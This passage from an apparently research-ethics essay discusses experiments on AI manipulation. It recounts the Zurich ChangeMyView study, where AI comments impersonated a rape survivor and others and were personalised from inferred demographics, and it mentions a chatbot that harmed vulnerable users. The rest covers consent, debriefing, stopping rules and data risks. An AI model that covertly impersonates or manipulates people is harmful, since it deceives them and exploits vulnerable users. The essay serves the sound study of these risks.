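In April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView, the forum that supplied the arguments for two of the belief studies, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had experimented on its members without telling them. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI. In some comments, the AI posed as someone it was not, for example a rape survivor, a counsellor for abuse victims or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers personalised some comments by having a language model guess the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

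The researchers replied that the test would have been unrealistic if people had known about it, and that they had checked every comment before posting. The university said its ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did.

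The argument about realism has some force, because people who know they are in an experiment may be more guarded. But participants can consent without knowing which group they are in. Everyone in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies consented, and the researchers still didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The Zurich researchers could have asked forum members to volunteer for a month in which some replies might come from AI. A general warning might make the volunteers harder to influence, but it would affect every group equally, so a comparison between two chatbots would remain fair.

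The false identities are harder to defend than the secrecy about who wrote the comments. Concealing a participant's group hides a detail of the design, but posing as a rape survivor manipulates people, and these people had not agreed to it. Even with everyone's consent, the experiment would not have established any of the four claims. It didn't involve chatbots trained on simulated users or with different horizons, and the researchers could not randomly assign the human comments they used for comparison.

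#### Debriefing and stopping

After an experiment that involves deception, researchers normally *debrief* participants by explaining what they hid and why. Google DeepMind's participants thought they were donating to real organisations and choosing between real investment funds, but the researchers had invented them all. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz about it. Passing the quiz shows that people understood the explanation, but not that the explanation undid the influence. Researchers would have to ask for the preference ratings again to find out whether it did.

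Debriefing conflicts with the follow-up. If researchers explain everything on the first day, the ratings a month later will reflect the explanation as well as the chatbot's influence. If they wait a month, participants will live with that influence until then. A delay may be acceptable when the chatbot has only changed which puzzle or podcast someone prefers, but it would be wrong if the chatbot had made someone doubt a friend.

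The researchers also need stopping rules, written down in advance. A single conversation could end if the participant seems distressed or mentions self-harm, with a trained person available to step in. Someone independent of the project could check the results regularly and stop a whole group if its members too often make choices that leave them worse off. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Five checks at the usual 5% threshold would raise one about 14% of the time even if the chatbot were harmless. That rate is acceptable when the aim is to protect participants, but the same threshold would be too lenient for announcing that a chatbot manipulates people.

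These rules matter most for the discovery claim. With a frozen chatbot, researchers can read thousands of test conversations before anyone uses it. If the chatbot keeps learning from people, participants would have to agree to talk to it before anyone can fully describe its behaviour. The researchers would have to test every new version before releasing it and restrict conversations to subjects where bad advice does little damage.

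The data could be dangerous too, because transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive AI. They also contain personal information. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported Hackenburg and colleagues' work, doesn't allow them to share most of their transcripts.

#### The people whom studies leave out

Ethical precautions tend to exclude the people who may be most at risk. Sabour and colleagues turned away anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition or was receiving treatment. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about fairly minor conflicts. Both decisions were sensible, but the users harmed by Williams and colleagues' chatbot had addictions, violent relationships and serious illnesses. A trial without such people could find no manipulation because it excluded everyone the chatbot would have manipulated.

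If the chatbot uses clues from users to choose whom to manipulate, the researchers can at least test how it would respond to vulnerable people who aren't in the study. They could give it realistic profiles of such people and read its replies, without showing them to anyone vulnerable. This would show whether the chatbot tries to manipulate such users, but not whether it would succeed.

Researchers could also work with a clinic to invite vulnerable people it already knows to an experiment with harmless stakes. Someone recovering from a gambling addiction might talk to a chatbot that tries to change which of two puzzles they prefer, while a control group talks to the untrained version. Gambling would never come up, and the participant's therapist could end the session at any time. The study could show whether such people are easier to influence in general. Researchers would still have to assume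 that someone who is easily talked into a different puzzle is also easily talked into placing a bet, because nobody should run the experiment that would test this directly.
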